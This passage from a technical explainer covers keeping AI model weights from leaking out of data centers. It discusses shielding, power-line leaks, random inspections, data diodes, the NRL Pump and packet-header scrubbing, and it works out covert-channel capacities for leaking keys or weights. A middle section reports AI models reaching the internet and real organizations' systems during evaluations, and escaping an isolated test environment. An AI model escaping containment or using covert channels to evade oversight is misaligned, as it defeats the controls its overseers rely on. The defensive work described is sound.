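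The sheet metal is a compromise. Thiergart and colleagues want racks that process protected weights to be enclosed to NSA 94-106, a US shielding specification that requires up to 100 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz. Following the ordinary rules for secure rooms is not enough to meet it, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. MIRI expects the standard to be difficult to meet around AI racks because of the openings for air, power and fiber, so it relies on jamming and sensors to make up for weaker walls.

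Power cables are hard to seal because a filter has to let the power through. Commercial filters block high frequencies but typically leave a range of several kilohertz open. MIRI estimates that a 10 kHz opening could carry 10 to 67 kbit/s, depending on the noise. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, which together could leak 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s. MIRI expects that adding noise to the cables and listening for signals through it would reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable.

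Even small leaks add up across a building. If 64 cables leak 20 bit/s each, together they leak about 1.3 kbit/s. The example facility with 200,000 GPUs has about 350 groups of racks, so if every group leaked 1 kbit/s, the total would be 350 kbit/s, enough to copy a 1 TB model in under nine months. To keep the whole facility within 2.5 kbit/s, each group could leak only about 7 bit/s. MIRI's target of a few kilobits per second applies to a single rack or group, so it constrains a thief who has compromised one group far better than a prover who controls all of them. The prover would still have to get the combined signals out of the building, where the defender can filter and jam them again.

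MIRI estimates that the materials for one group would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of its eight racks at $4 million each. The total for the example facility would be $12 million to $52 million. Power filters are probably the largest item, but manufacturers mostly make them to order, and MIRI had difficulty determining their cost in mass production. Training would be more expensive to monitor than customer service because far more fibers connect the groups. Equipment that receives the light on each of those fibers and sends out fresh light could add a few percent to the cost of the servers.

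The estimate also excludes guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks to examine their parts could cost $40 million each time, nearly as much as the upper estimate for equipping the whole building. MIRI is unsure whether even such an inspection would favor the defender against the best-hidden devices. It also leaves aside whether jamming would be legal, and invites readers to challenge its claim that the list of physical channels is complete. The design has no defense against a fast channel missing from that list. MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before trusting the design.

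### Random inspections

Inspectors can check some things across most of a facility, such as how much radio power leaks through an enclosure. Opening a server takes it out of service, and X-raying its parts or cutting them up is slower still, so inspectors have to choose a sample at random. If a fraction *p* of the racks contains a hidden device, and inspectors examine *n* racks, they find at least one device with probability

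1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The example facility has about 2,800 racks. Suppose 1% of them, or 28 racks, contain a hidden transmitter. Inspecting ten racks at random gives about a 10% chance of finding one, inspecting 100 gives 63%, and inspecting 300 gives 95%. The number of racks to inspect depends on the fraction that contain transmitters and hardly at all on the size of the facility, so sampling is efficient against widespread cheating. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for records of network traffic. If a prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing it.

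Checking a rack takes much more work than checking a record, and a prover may need only one transmitter. If a single rack out of 2,800 contains one, 300 inspections have only an 11% chance of finding it. The formula also holds only if inspectors never overlook a device in a rack they examine. If they miss half the devices in those racks, the 95% in the example falls to 78%. Further visits improve the odds if the device stays in place, so they have to be unannounced to keep anyone from moving it in time. An 11% risk may deter a government that would lose a great deal by being caught. The defender still depends on the enclosures, filters and noise against devices that inspectors miss.

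### Connections that nobody knew were open

An ordinary connection that everyone believes is closed can be left open by mistake, and it can carry far more data than a hidden transmitter, which takes effort to build and install. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a mistake. During tests in an environment run by Irregular, an evaluation partner, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had stated in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

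The review also missed a set of test runs with internet access, as Anthropic reported in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The review had covered about 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Staff found the missed runs in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, and one was a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and found no other incident as serious.

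These were test environments, and the perimeter of a guarded data center should have fewer connections and change less often, but an inventory of its connections can fail in the same way. A list compiled from network diagrams and configuration files repeats any errors in them, and a search limited to the places where people expect a connection misses any that are elsewhere. Anthropic's last search was better because it looked for traces of actual traffic. A defender can likewise compare the traffic on every outside line with the list, and try to reach the outside from within. Each connection also needs a named person responsible for it, especially where two organizations share the work and each may assume that the other has closed it.

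Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and, by default, to permit only one outside connection, to the model itself. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This makes an incomplete inventory of connections less dangerous, because a forgotten connection stops working and someone complains. If the network allowed unlisted traffic, the connection might go unnoticed for months.

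Such checks find connections that people have left open, but they may miss flaws in the software meant to keep connections closed. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A defender can reduce that risk by relying less on software to block paths and by removing cables the facility doesn't need.

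## Using one-way links, and what they cannot do

The data center must keep some network cables because it needs models, data and prompts from outside. A firewall can restrict what those cables carry, but it is software, so an intruder who finds a flaw in it can rewrite its rules. A data diode controls only the direction in which data travels, but it does so in hardware that software cannot alter.

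### How an optical diode works

An ordinary fiber-optic connection uses two strands of glass, one for each direction. The device at each end has a transmitter that sends light into one strand and a receiver that detects light from the other. Leaving out the return strand makes the connection one-way.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built for about $70 from two network converters and a fiber splitter. The sending converter passes data only when it receives a signal, so the splitter returns some of that converter's light to it and sends the rest to the receiving converter. Electrical tape covers the receiving converter's transmitter. An attacker who controlled every program on the receiving side still could not send anything back over this link.

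Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, and their main users are governments and nuclear power plants. The $70 version works on the same principle, but its receiving converter contains a working transmitter. Anyone who can reach the box can peel off the tape and plug in a fiber. An operator who trusts their own staff may accept that risk, but an inspector would want a receiver built without a transmitter, in a casing that would reveal any tampering.

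### Sending data without acknowledgements

Computers normally exchange files using TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges the data and the sender resends whatever goes missing. TCP cannot open a connection through a diode because opening one requires a reply. Engineers therefore end the protocol on each side. A program on the sending side accepts the TCP connection, acknowledges the data, extracts the content and sends it through the diode in packets that need no reply. A program on the receiving side opens a new connection to the real destination and delivers the content. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, lists this "network protocol termination" among the uses of diodes. The acknowledgement that the original sender gets shows only that the data reached the near side of the diode.

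If a packet disappears after that, the receiver cannot request it again. Story and den Besten measured how often this happens by sending one gigabit of random data through their diode 10,000 times with each of many software settings. On Linux computers, 99.99% of the losses occurred because the receiving program emptied its buffer too slowly and it overflowed, not because of the fiber. Having one part of the program read from the network while another writes out the data prevented most of these overflows.

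Limiting the sender's rate also helps, though less predictably. When a single part of the receiving program did all the work, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s, compared with 99.6% at full speed. Story and den Besten therefore recommend keeping the rate steady, with padding if necessary.

Another remedy is to send the data more than once. Losses tend to come in clusters, so a copy sent immediately after the original is likely to be lost with it. The researchers' program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, which protects against the loss of up to 100 packets in a row. Error-correcting codes in principle require less extra data. The sender computes extra packets from the data, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct missing ones, though this fails if a cluster of losses is large enough.

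| Program | Protection against loss | Successful transfers | Time for 1 Gbit | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 1.07 s, plus a 1 s wait at the end | 0.93 Gbit/s while sending |
| lidi, default setting | 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s | 0.90 Gbit/s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s | 0.62 Gbit/s |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s | 0.43 Gbit/s |
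| Minimal test program | Rate limit of 500 Mbit/s | 100% | 2.45 s | 0.41 Gbit/s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, rate limit of 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s | 0.25 Gbit/s |

At lidi's reliable setting, a 1 TB model would take about 3.6 hours to load. The model contains 8,000 times as much data as one of these tests, so small failure rates matter. If each gigabit arrived intact 99.95% of the time, the whole model would have less than a 2% chance of arriving undamaged. Even after 10,000 successes in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would damage two or three of the model's 8,000 one-gigabit pieces. The sender should therefore attach a hash to each piece, so that the receiver can recognize damage, and send the file again to fill the gaps. Repetition is a minor burden for weights, which are loaded only occasionally, but it delays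 live traffic.

### Inward and outward diodes

A diode that points into the facility protects secrets. Story and den Besten connect this to the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of security rules from the 1970s that lets information flow from a less secret system to a more secret one but never back. If no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even when an attacker controls it. The residual bandwidth for outgoing network traffic on that link is zero.

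With an inbound-only link, the facility cannot answer a customer, confirm that a file has arrived or show a remote administrator the result of a command. Hostile data can still get in and sabotage the model, even though it cannot send information out. Thiergart and colleagues want all external data to wait in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated screening and human review, but they concede that reliably detecting hostile content remains an unsolved research problem.

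A link that carries data only inward is enough when the users are inside the boundary. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network and serves researchers from the US nuclear security laboratories. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, an OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. The weights only had to go in once, and the answers can stay on the classified network. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for a single terminal, which runs the model itself and receives data only by broadcast or through a diode.

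A diode that only lets data out of the facility protects the machines inside from intrusion. This follows the Biba model, a counterpart of Bell–LaPadula, in which less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted system that receives nothing from them. A nuclear plant can use such a diode to let outsiders monitor its instruments without letting them operate the controls.

An outward diode does not restrict what the facility sends. A fast one installed for logs could also carry out the model weights, and even a slow one could leak something valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a thief who copies encrypted weights from a backup service and then needs only the small key to decrypt them. If that key is inside the facility, 256 log entries with one bit hidden in each could carry it out.

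The Australian Signals Directorate warns against treating a diode as a complete defense. There are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in complex content, and the agency concludes that a cross-domain system can only reduce the bandwidth available for hidden data.

### The acknowledgement problem and the Pump

Many inward transfers would work better if the outside computer received confirmation that each message had arrived. An engineer could add a return path that carries only identical acknowledgements, so that their contents cannot carry data. But a program inside the facility would still control when each one is sent, which creates a timing channel.

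Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculated how much this channel could carry. Suppose that the shortest possible wait for an acknowledgement is *t* seconds, and that a hostile program inside sends a 0 by waiting *t* and a 1 by waiting 2*t*. Each message ends with either a short wait or a long one, so the number of different messages that fit into a time *k* is

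*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − *t*) + *N*(*k* − 2*t*)

This is the rule for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each term is the sum of the two before it. It gives a capacity of log₂((1 + √5)/2)/*t*, or about 0.69/*t* bits per second. Using longer waits as additional symbols raises the capacity toward 1/*t* bits per second. If *t* is one millisecond, the channel could leak up to 1,000 bits per second.

An obvious remedy is to send acknowledgements very slowly, but that slows honest transfers as well. Kang and Moskowitz, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, instead proposed a trusted device called the Pump:

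1. The outside computer sends a message to the Pump and waits.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer with room for *n* messages. After a random delay, it sends its own acknowledgement to the outside computer.
3. Separately, the Pump delivers the stored messages to the inside computer, which acknowledges them to the Pump. Those acknowledgements go no further.
4. The Pump keeps a moving average of the inside computer's last *m* response times. It adjusts the random delay so that the outside computer waits about as long, on average, as the inside computer takes to respond.

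The adjustment in step 4 keeps the buffer from filling up. If the Pump acknowledged every message immediately, a fast sender would soon fill a slow receiver's buffer. Each new message would then have to wait until the inside computer removed an old one, and a hostile program on that computer would control the timing again. If the Pump waited too long to acknowledge messages, it would delay the sender even when the buffer had room. Matching the two averages avoids both problems, so honest users lose almost no speed.

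The random delays follow an exponential distribution, so long delays are rare but there is no maximum. If the delays were capped, a hostile program could stall for longer than the maximum, and the receiver would know that the delay was not random.

A hostile program can still fill the buffer or shift the average by responding slowly. But changing one response time shifts the average by only 1/*m* as much, and a long stall also slows the acknowledgements that follow. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak rate at 1/(*nt*), which is *n* times lower than without these defenses. With the example's one-millisecond wait, a buffer of 100 messages would cut the leak from 1,000 to 10 bits per second. At that rate, 1 TB of weights would take 25,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds.

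Kang and Moskowitz did not fully prove that bound. For a program that signals by shifting the average, they gave reasons to think the bound holds but left the full analysis open. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) later derived an upper bound by treating the Pump as a communication system with feedback, and constructed a method of sending information through it. If the random delays have a maximum, this method can leak information indefinitely at some rate above zero. If the delays have no maximum, it can send only a finite number of bits.

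Kang and Moskowitz acknowledged that a practical Pump would eventually have to cut off its longest delays, which puts real devices in the leakier category. A thief may also need only a finite number of bits. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to measure how dangerous a channel is. Capacity is a long-run rate, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a secret only a few bits long.

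### Networks of users and a simpler Pump

*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to many senders and receivers, which must also share the device fairly and not block one another. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes the device as a single box between two networks, with a separate workstation for its administrator. Its buffer keeps its contents through a power failure. The box is more restrictive than an ordinary router, to keep a hostile program outside from probing for programs inside and learning which ones exist.

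Programs called wrappers run on the computers on either side of the Pump and translate between ordinary applications and the Pump's own protocol. Secrecy does not depend on the wrappers, so an operator can change one without re-examining the Pump, and the part that needs close scrutiny stays small. Wrappers cannot make every application work, because the Pump returns only simple acknowledgements. It suits tasks such as copying updates from an outside database to an inside one.

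In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, slides from a 1997 talk, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues call the original Pump "very hard to analyze". Their alternative, the Quantized Pump, has two trusted parts, one facing each network. Every *T* seconds, the inside part sends exactly one bit to the outside part, which raises or lowers the data rate by a fixed step accordingly. The return channel can therefore carry at most 1/*T* bits per second, whatever a hostile program does.

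This certainty requires a larger buffer, because the outside part may take a long time to slow down enough after the inside computer falls behind. For a link that carries up to 100 megabytes per second, changes speed in steps of 1 megabyte per second, and leaks one bit per second, the researchers' formula gives a buffer that might have to hold about 5 gigabytes. A version that drops the rate straight to zero when the inside falls behind needs only 100 megabytes, but achieves 45% of the throughput. An intermediate version, which makes each reduction twice as large as the last, achieves 90% with roughly 600 megabytes. Reducing the leak to one bit every thousand seconds would make all three buffers a thousand times larger. Memory is cheap enough that the 5-gigabyte version looks like the best choice for most links, and its leak rate is much easier to defend to a skeptical inspector than the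 original Pump's.

### Two diodes in opposite directions

Neither an inward diode nor a Pump can carry a model's answers out. A company that serves outside customers needs to bring prompts in and send answers out. It could use one diode for each, but even with both working as designed, together they would form a two-way connection. Because information could then leave and untrusted information could enter, the diodes would no longer guarantee secrecy or protection from corruption.

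The Australian Signals Directorate describes the resulting threat, in which an outsider sends malicious software into the protected network to leak data through the return path. In an AI facility, that software could arrive in a customer's upload. If it takes over a server that can read the weights, it can send them out disguised as answers. Security then depends on the machines between the diodes and on any filters that check those machines' output.

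The pair still has advantages over an ordinary cable. Every message must pass through programs that terminate the protocol on each side, so an outsider cannot open a direct connection to a machine inside. The operator can also give each direction its own filter and speed, which makes an outbound cap easier to enforce.

Ending the protocol also reduces traffic. The example facility with 200,000 GPUs produces 6.8 Gbit/s of bare token numbers, which would fit on 11 links running at lidi's reliable rate of 0.62 Gbit/s. With the text wrappers included, it would need more than 1,000 such links, so it makes sense to add the wrappers outside the diode. Faster optics would reduce both link counts by the same factor.

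RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect models at Security Level 5. The design combines data diodes, strict partitioning of the facility, and formally verified protocols for communication across its internal boundaries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design obeys stated rules. This is easier for small, simple components, so RAND calls for purpose-built designs with minimal features, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

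Partitioning addresses the main weakness of the two-diode loop. For example, if the program that reads customers' uploads runs in a different partition from the weights, an attacker who takes over that program does not immediately get the weights. A verified protocol can then restrict what passes between the partitions. But a proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, as Millen found with the disk quota. A protocol proven to pass only correctly formatted answers would still pass a message hidden in their wording.

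In return for this protection, RAND accepts that the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software alone would seriously handicap a company that updates its models often. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit their wider use. It argues that developers can build the facilities today with proven technologies, and urges developers to begin detailed design and prototyping. Diodes and verified components exist, but the cost and speed of the complete system will remain uncertain until someone builds a prototype.

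### Weight enclaves and physical media

Thiergart and colleagues' isolated network serves only the laboratory, which avoids the problem of outside customers. The network can span several sites, with links that pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The Weight Enclaves inside this network follow stricter rules. Each enclave must fit within a single facility and run only tested and signed code, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. AI models run their research experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

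The draft requires large files to be sent on encrypted physical media. This works well for weights, which can be carried in a briefcase, but badly for ordinary training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate traffic between groups of machines at 100 gigabytes per second, or 8.6 petabytes a day. Couriers would have to carry nearly 300 drives of 30 TB every day, and each correction to the model would arrive hours too late to be useful.

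Training across several sites might still be possible if the sites rarely exchange data. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media, so a 90-day training run would have only about 90 exchanges. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be safe enough to replace physical delivery.

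Physical media also need safeguards, because a drive that leaves the building bypasses the outbound cap. Encryption protects the data if somebody steals the drive on the road, but it also prevents a guard at the door from seeing what the drive contains, so someone has to check the contents before they are encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize critical operations involving protected models, and copying weights to a drive should count as one.

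### Choosing a link for each task

| Task | Suitable link | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loading weights or training data | Inward diode, or drives carried in | Hostile content; no confirmation of arrival |
| Receiving database updates | Pump | A slow leak through the timing of acknowledgements |
| Training at one site | Inward diode for the data | The finished model cannot leave over the link |
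| Training across several sites | Drives carried between enclaves | Hours of delay in every exchange |
| Serving users inside the facility | Inward diode | Users have to come to the facility |
| Serving outside customers | Two opposed diodes with filters | Information hidden in the answers |
| Sending logs out | Slow outward diode | Information hidden in the logs |

Logs are the easiest of the outgoing flows to reduce. Staff inside the facility can read the detailed records, and people outside may need to know only whether the machines are working. Suppose the facility sends one of 16 agreed status codes every minute, on a fixed schedule. Each code carries 4 bits, so a hostile program that chose every code could leak no more than 0.07 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take 64 minutes, and leaking 1 TB of weights would take almost four million years.

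## Scrubbing packet headers

Every packet that carries an answer to an outside customer needs a header, and some header fields let the sender choose their values. IP, the protocol that carries packets across the internet, gives each packet a 16-bit identifier so that the receiver can reassemble it if a router splits it. If a hostile program could freely choose the identifier in every packet leaving the example facility, then at 400 million packets per second it could leak 6.4 Gbit/s, enough to send 1 TB of weights in 21 minutes. A normalizer rewrites the header so that the sender no longer controls such fields.

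### A normalizer for intrusion detection

Engineers first built normalizers to help intrusion detectors, which watch passing traffic for signs of attack. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) describes how an attacker could evade a detector by sending traffic that different computers interpret differently. If two packets contain conflicting versions of the same text, some operating systems keep the first version and others keep the second. A detector that assumes the wrong one misses the attack, and the number of possible readings can double with each conflict. The normalizer sits in front of the detector and forwards only one version, so the detector and the target receive the same text.

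To find these ambiguities, the researchers examined every field in each protocol's header. They considered the field's possible values, what those values meant, how an attacker might exploit them, how the normalizer could respond, and what legitimate traffic would lose as a result. They also normalized fields for which they knew of no attack, in case they had missed one. They listed 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, 9 for ICMP, which carries error messages and diagnostics, and 2 for UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP. Their program, norm, performed 54 of them.

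| IP field | Proposed treatment | What honest traffic may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved bit | Clear it | Nothing |
| Service class | Clear it | Priority for urgent traffic, if the site uses it |
| "Don't fragment" flag | Clear it | A way to find the largest packet a route can carry |
| Time to live, which limits how many routers a packet may pass | Raise low values to a minimum | Route tracing, and protection against packets that circulate forever |
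| Identifier | Scramble it reversibly | Diagnostics that report the number back |
| Options | Remove them | Some diagnostics and special routing |

Handley and colleagues noted that the padding after the options could hide data, as could many other fields, but they considered preventing this "not a normalizer task". They also warned that a normalizer can do little to stop covert communication if an attacker controls both ends of a connection. A defender at the edge of an AI facility has to assume that the attacker does, with a hidden sender inside and an accomplice outside.

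The 2001 rules therefore leave many channels open. Norm raises a low time-to-live value because the packet might otherwise pass the detector and expire before reaching its target. It leaves higher values alone, so a sender could still signal by choosing among them. None of the 73 normalizations replaces a connection's source port or initial sequence number, since neither causes ambiguity. A gateway meant to stop covert channels has to remove the sender's choice even when every option is legitimate.

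### Minimal requisite fidelity

Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, used normalization to remove hidden messages. They built a working warden for internet traffic and knew of no earlier published one. They based it on what they called minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy high enough for honest users but too low for hidden messages to survive.

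A warden can add faint noise to a photograph, but nobody can say exactly how much noise viewers will tolerate, because that depends on what people can see. A well-coded hidden message may survive that much noise. A model's answer poses a similar problem, since many different wordings would satisfy the reader.

The warden can't safely add noise to a header, because changing one bit of an address sends the packet to the wrong place. But a written specification defines what each header field means, so the warden can work out which bits the receiver needs and overwrite the rest. Fisk and colleagues concluded that this gives high assurance of completely eliminating certain channels.

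The word "certain" matters because some fields contain information that the receiver needs and only the sender knows. TCP's window field, for example, gives the amount of additional data a computer is ready to accept. If the warden replaced it with a constant, the other side might send too much or too little. A hostile program can therefore still signal by varying the window within plausible limits. A 2001 project page from Los Alamos National Laboratory had described the same idea more broadly, as able to eliminate "any" covert channel in structured data.

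### Four treatments for header fields

For most fields, the specification points to one of four treatments:

| Kind of field | Examples | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Reserved bits, padding | Writes a constant |
| Derivable | Lengths, checksums | Recomputes the value from the packet |
| Must be unpredictable | Source port, initial sequence number, session identifier | Writes its own random number |
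| Needed by the receiver | Acknowledgement number, port to which a reply goes | Translates between the original number and its replacement, using a table |

The gateway can also use a constant for fields that could vary but don't need to, such as the time to live. It should write optional fields in a standard order, since their order can carry a message even if their contents cannot. After any other change, the gateway has to recompute the checksum, which is a number calculated from the packet to reveal transmission errors.

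Cankaya and colleagues point out that an outsider who can predict a connection's ports and sequence numbers may be able to hijack the connection. The gateway therefore replaces these values with random numbers rather than constants. In their design, the prover and verifier generate the random numbers jointly so that neither can hide a message in them.

The reversible scrambling that Handley and colleagues proposed for identifiers would be too weak here. A fixed key always turns the same original number into the same scrambled number, which preserves patterns of repetition. Using a fresh random number for each packet removes those patterns, but all fragments of a split packet must share one identifier. The simplest solution is to reassemble split packets at the gateway and forbid further splitting.

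Some protocols may not fit any of these treatments, and it is safest to block them. Norm let several less common protocols through unchanged, which was reasonable for a campus network but would leave a gap in a sealed facility.

The official specifications are little help in finding such gaps. Caviglione and Mazurczyk, in *You Can't Do That On Protocols Anymore*, searched every standards document the Internet Engineering Task Force had published up to August 2023. Only 76 were relevant to covert channels, and many of those contained little detail. The 2004 specification for one field in IPv6, the newer version of IP, did not mention the risk of covert channels. Outside researchers described 22 covert channels in IPv6 in 2006, and the field's updated specification included a warning in 2011. A gateway's designers therefore have to examine every permitted protocol themselves, and permitting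 fewer protocols reduces the work.

### Replacing the source port

A port number tells a computer which program a packet is for. When a computer opens a connection, it picks a source port, typically between 32,768 and 60,999, and the other computer sends its replies there. Any unused number in the range works equally well. The range contains 28,232 numbers, so the choice can carry

log₂(28,232) ≈ 14.8 bits

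or about 15 bits per connection. A facility that opened 1,000 connections per second, perhaps to fetch data, could leak 14.8 kbit/s in this way. That is almost six times the prudent budget of 2.5 kbit/s for a 1 TB model. A 256-bit key would fit into 18 connections.

The gateway closes this channel as follows:

1. A machine inside opens a connection from port 41,000 to port 443 on an outside server.
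2. The gateway takes the next number from its random supply, say 52,417, and writes it in place of 41,000. It records both numbers in a table, together with the two computers' addresses and the server's port.
3. The server sends its reply to port 52,417.
4. The gateway checks that the reply came from port 443, looks up the connection in its table, and changes the destination back to 41,000.

The outside server cannot infer the machine's original port choice from the number 52,417, so the port no longer leaks information. However, the machine can still choose when to open a connection and which permitted server to contact.

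A customer who opens a connection chooses its source port and could use that choice to send a message into the facility. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a customer choosing between just two ports could send about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests per second. Their gateway also randomizes these ports, keeping a second table for connections from outside. Randomizing them achieves little by itself, because a customer can hide far more in the text of a prompt.

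### Translating sequence numbers

TCP numbers every byte it sends so that the receiver can put the data in order and notice if any is missing. Each side starts counting from a 32-bit initial sequence number that it chooses. This number is a larger covert channel than the source port, and it is also available when a customer opens the connection, because the facility's machine chooses one for its reply.

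The gateway replaces the initial number with a random one and stores the difference as an offset. If the machine inside starts at 5,000,000 and the gateway's random number is 8,200,000, the offset is 3,200,000.

| Event | Number seen inside | Number seen outside |
|---|---|---|
| Inside machine opens the connection | 5,000,000 | 8,200,000 |
| Outside server acknowledges this | 5,000,001 | 8,200,001 |
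| Inside machine sends 1,000 bytes | 5,000,001 | 8,200,001 |
| Outside server acknowledges them | 5,001,001 | 8,201,001 |

The gateway adds the offset to outgoing sequence numbers and subtracts it from incoming acknowledgement numbers. Sequence numbers wrap around to zero at 2³². The outside server has its own initial sequence number, so a gateway that cleans both directions needs a second offset, which it adds to incoming sequence numbers and subtracts from outgoing acknowledgement numbers. Some TCP options also contain sequence numbers, and the gateway has to translate those or remove the options.

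It must make these corrections on every packet until the connection closes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the necessary records take about 200 bytes per connection.

A facility can also reduce both channels by opening fewer connections, since the sender chooses a port and an initial sequence number only once per connection. For instance, servers outside the boundary could combine the traffic of many customers into a few connections that stay open for days. Very little could then leak through the ports and initial sequence numbers, even if the gateway failed to randomize them.

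### What rewriting breaks

Scrubbing headers can disrupt diagnostic tools. Traceroute, for example, maps a route by sending packets set to expire along the way, so it fails if the gateway resets their time to live. Error messages usually quote the header of the packet that caused the problem, so the gateway has to translate the numbers in the quoted header as well, or the machine inside won't recognize them. Losing some diagnostics is tolerable at a sealed boundary, because the operator can run separate diagnostics on each side and outsiders have no need to map the inside.

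Restarting the gateway is more disruptive because the gateway loses track of open connections, a problem that Handley and colleagues call a cold start. They expected regular restarts because operators have to restart such devices to update them, and an attacker might force a restart by exploiting a bug. They proposed stripping the content from an unfamiliar incoming packet and forwarding the rest as a probe. If the machine inside acknowledged the probe, the connection was genuine and the normalizer could start tracking it again.

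That remedy does not help a gateway that translates sequence numbers, because the random offsets exist only in its table and without them it cannot match the two sides of a connection. The operator can keep a copy of the table on a standby device or let every connection fail and have customers reconnect. Reconnecting is a minor nuisance for someone waiting for a chatbot's answer but a greater one for someone in the middle of a long file transfer.

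An attacker can also try to fill the table with bogus connections. Handley and colleagues assumed the machines inside were trustworthy, so when under attack, their normalizer recorded a connection only after one of those machines sent traffic on it. In an AI facility, the machines inside may belong to the adversary, so the gateway needs to limit how many connections each one can hold open.

The gateway also has to delete its records of closed connections, or its table fills up. TCP lets a computer end a connection abruptly with a reset packet, but that packet may get lost, and if the gateway deletes the record too soon, it breaks a working connection. Norm sent a probe after each reset and kept the record until the other computer confirmed that the connection was closed. This works unless the two computers collude, which is another reason for a firm limit.

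When the table is full, the gateway should refuse new connections and never forward packets it cannot clean. This lets an attacker interrupt the service by filling the table, but an interruption is usually less harmful than a leak.

The gateway also needs a policy for encrypted content, which it cannot read. Assuming that encrypted traffic is legitimate, a common policy, would let a colluding pair send anything. The alternative is to block all encrypted connections except those on an approved list. Where the links inside a building are also encrypted, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway records hashes of the encrypted content, and the prover can later decrypt that content for checking. They note that a prover who can freely choose the encryption keys might hide information in them.

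A tunnel, which wraps each packet inside another, can leak information even when its encryption is sound. Caviglione and Mazurczyk describe standards that make the tunnel copy congestion information from the inner header to the outer one, so that routers on the way can use it. A sender inside can set those bits, and anyone watching the tunnel can read them. A laboratory that connects several sites over encrypted links, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, therefore has to clean the inner headers before encryption or the outer headers after it.

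### Ending connections at the gateway

A gateway can also act as a proxy, which ends each connection and opens a new one on the other side, much as the programs on either side of a data diode do. The proxy writes the outgoing headers from scratch, so it passes on none of the original fields. This works even for fields that are hard to scrub, such as the window, because the proxy fills in how much data the proxy itself can accept.

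A proxy does more work for each connection because it must store data in both directions until the recipient acknowledges it, resend whatever gets lost, and keep timers for both connections. *Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004) describes a compromise developed at about the same time as norm. Its scrubber normally stores only the data coming from the untrusted side and leaves resending and timing to the computers at either end.

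They compared the two approaches on a gigabit network, using a 733-megahertz computer to connect web servers with their clients. The scrubber was nearly as fast as a plain bridge, which forwards packets without cleaning them, while the Squid proxy was considerably slower. The researchers made the test harder by treating the servers, which send most of the data, as untrusted. An AI facility's answers also come from the untrusted side.

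The test probably exaggerates how much a proxy inherently slows traffic. Squid ran as an ordinary application, so the computer had to copy data between it and the operating system. The scrubber avoided this copying by running inside the operating system. Watson and colleagues attributed much of Squid's slowness to the copying.

For an operator guarding weights, a proxy is the better default. It drops even the fields its designers overlooked, whereas the designers of a rewriting gateway must identify every field that could carry a message. But a proxy contains more software, which has to process packets from potentially hostile machines, and a serious flaw could let an intruder take it over. This drawback matters more in an arms-control setting, where two rivals must both be able to examine the device. Cankaya and colleagues chose to rewrite packets, so their design depends on a complete list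 of fields.

### From 100 megabits to hundreds of gigabits

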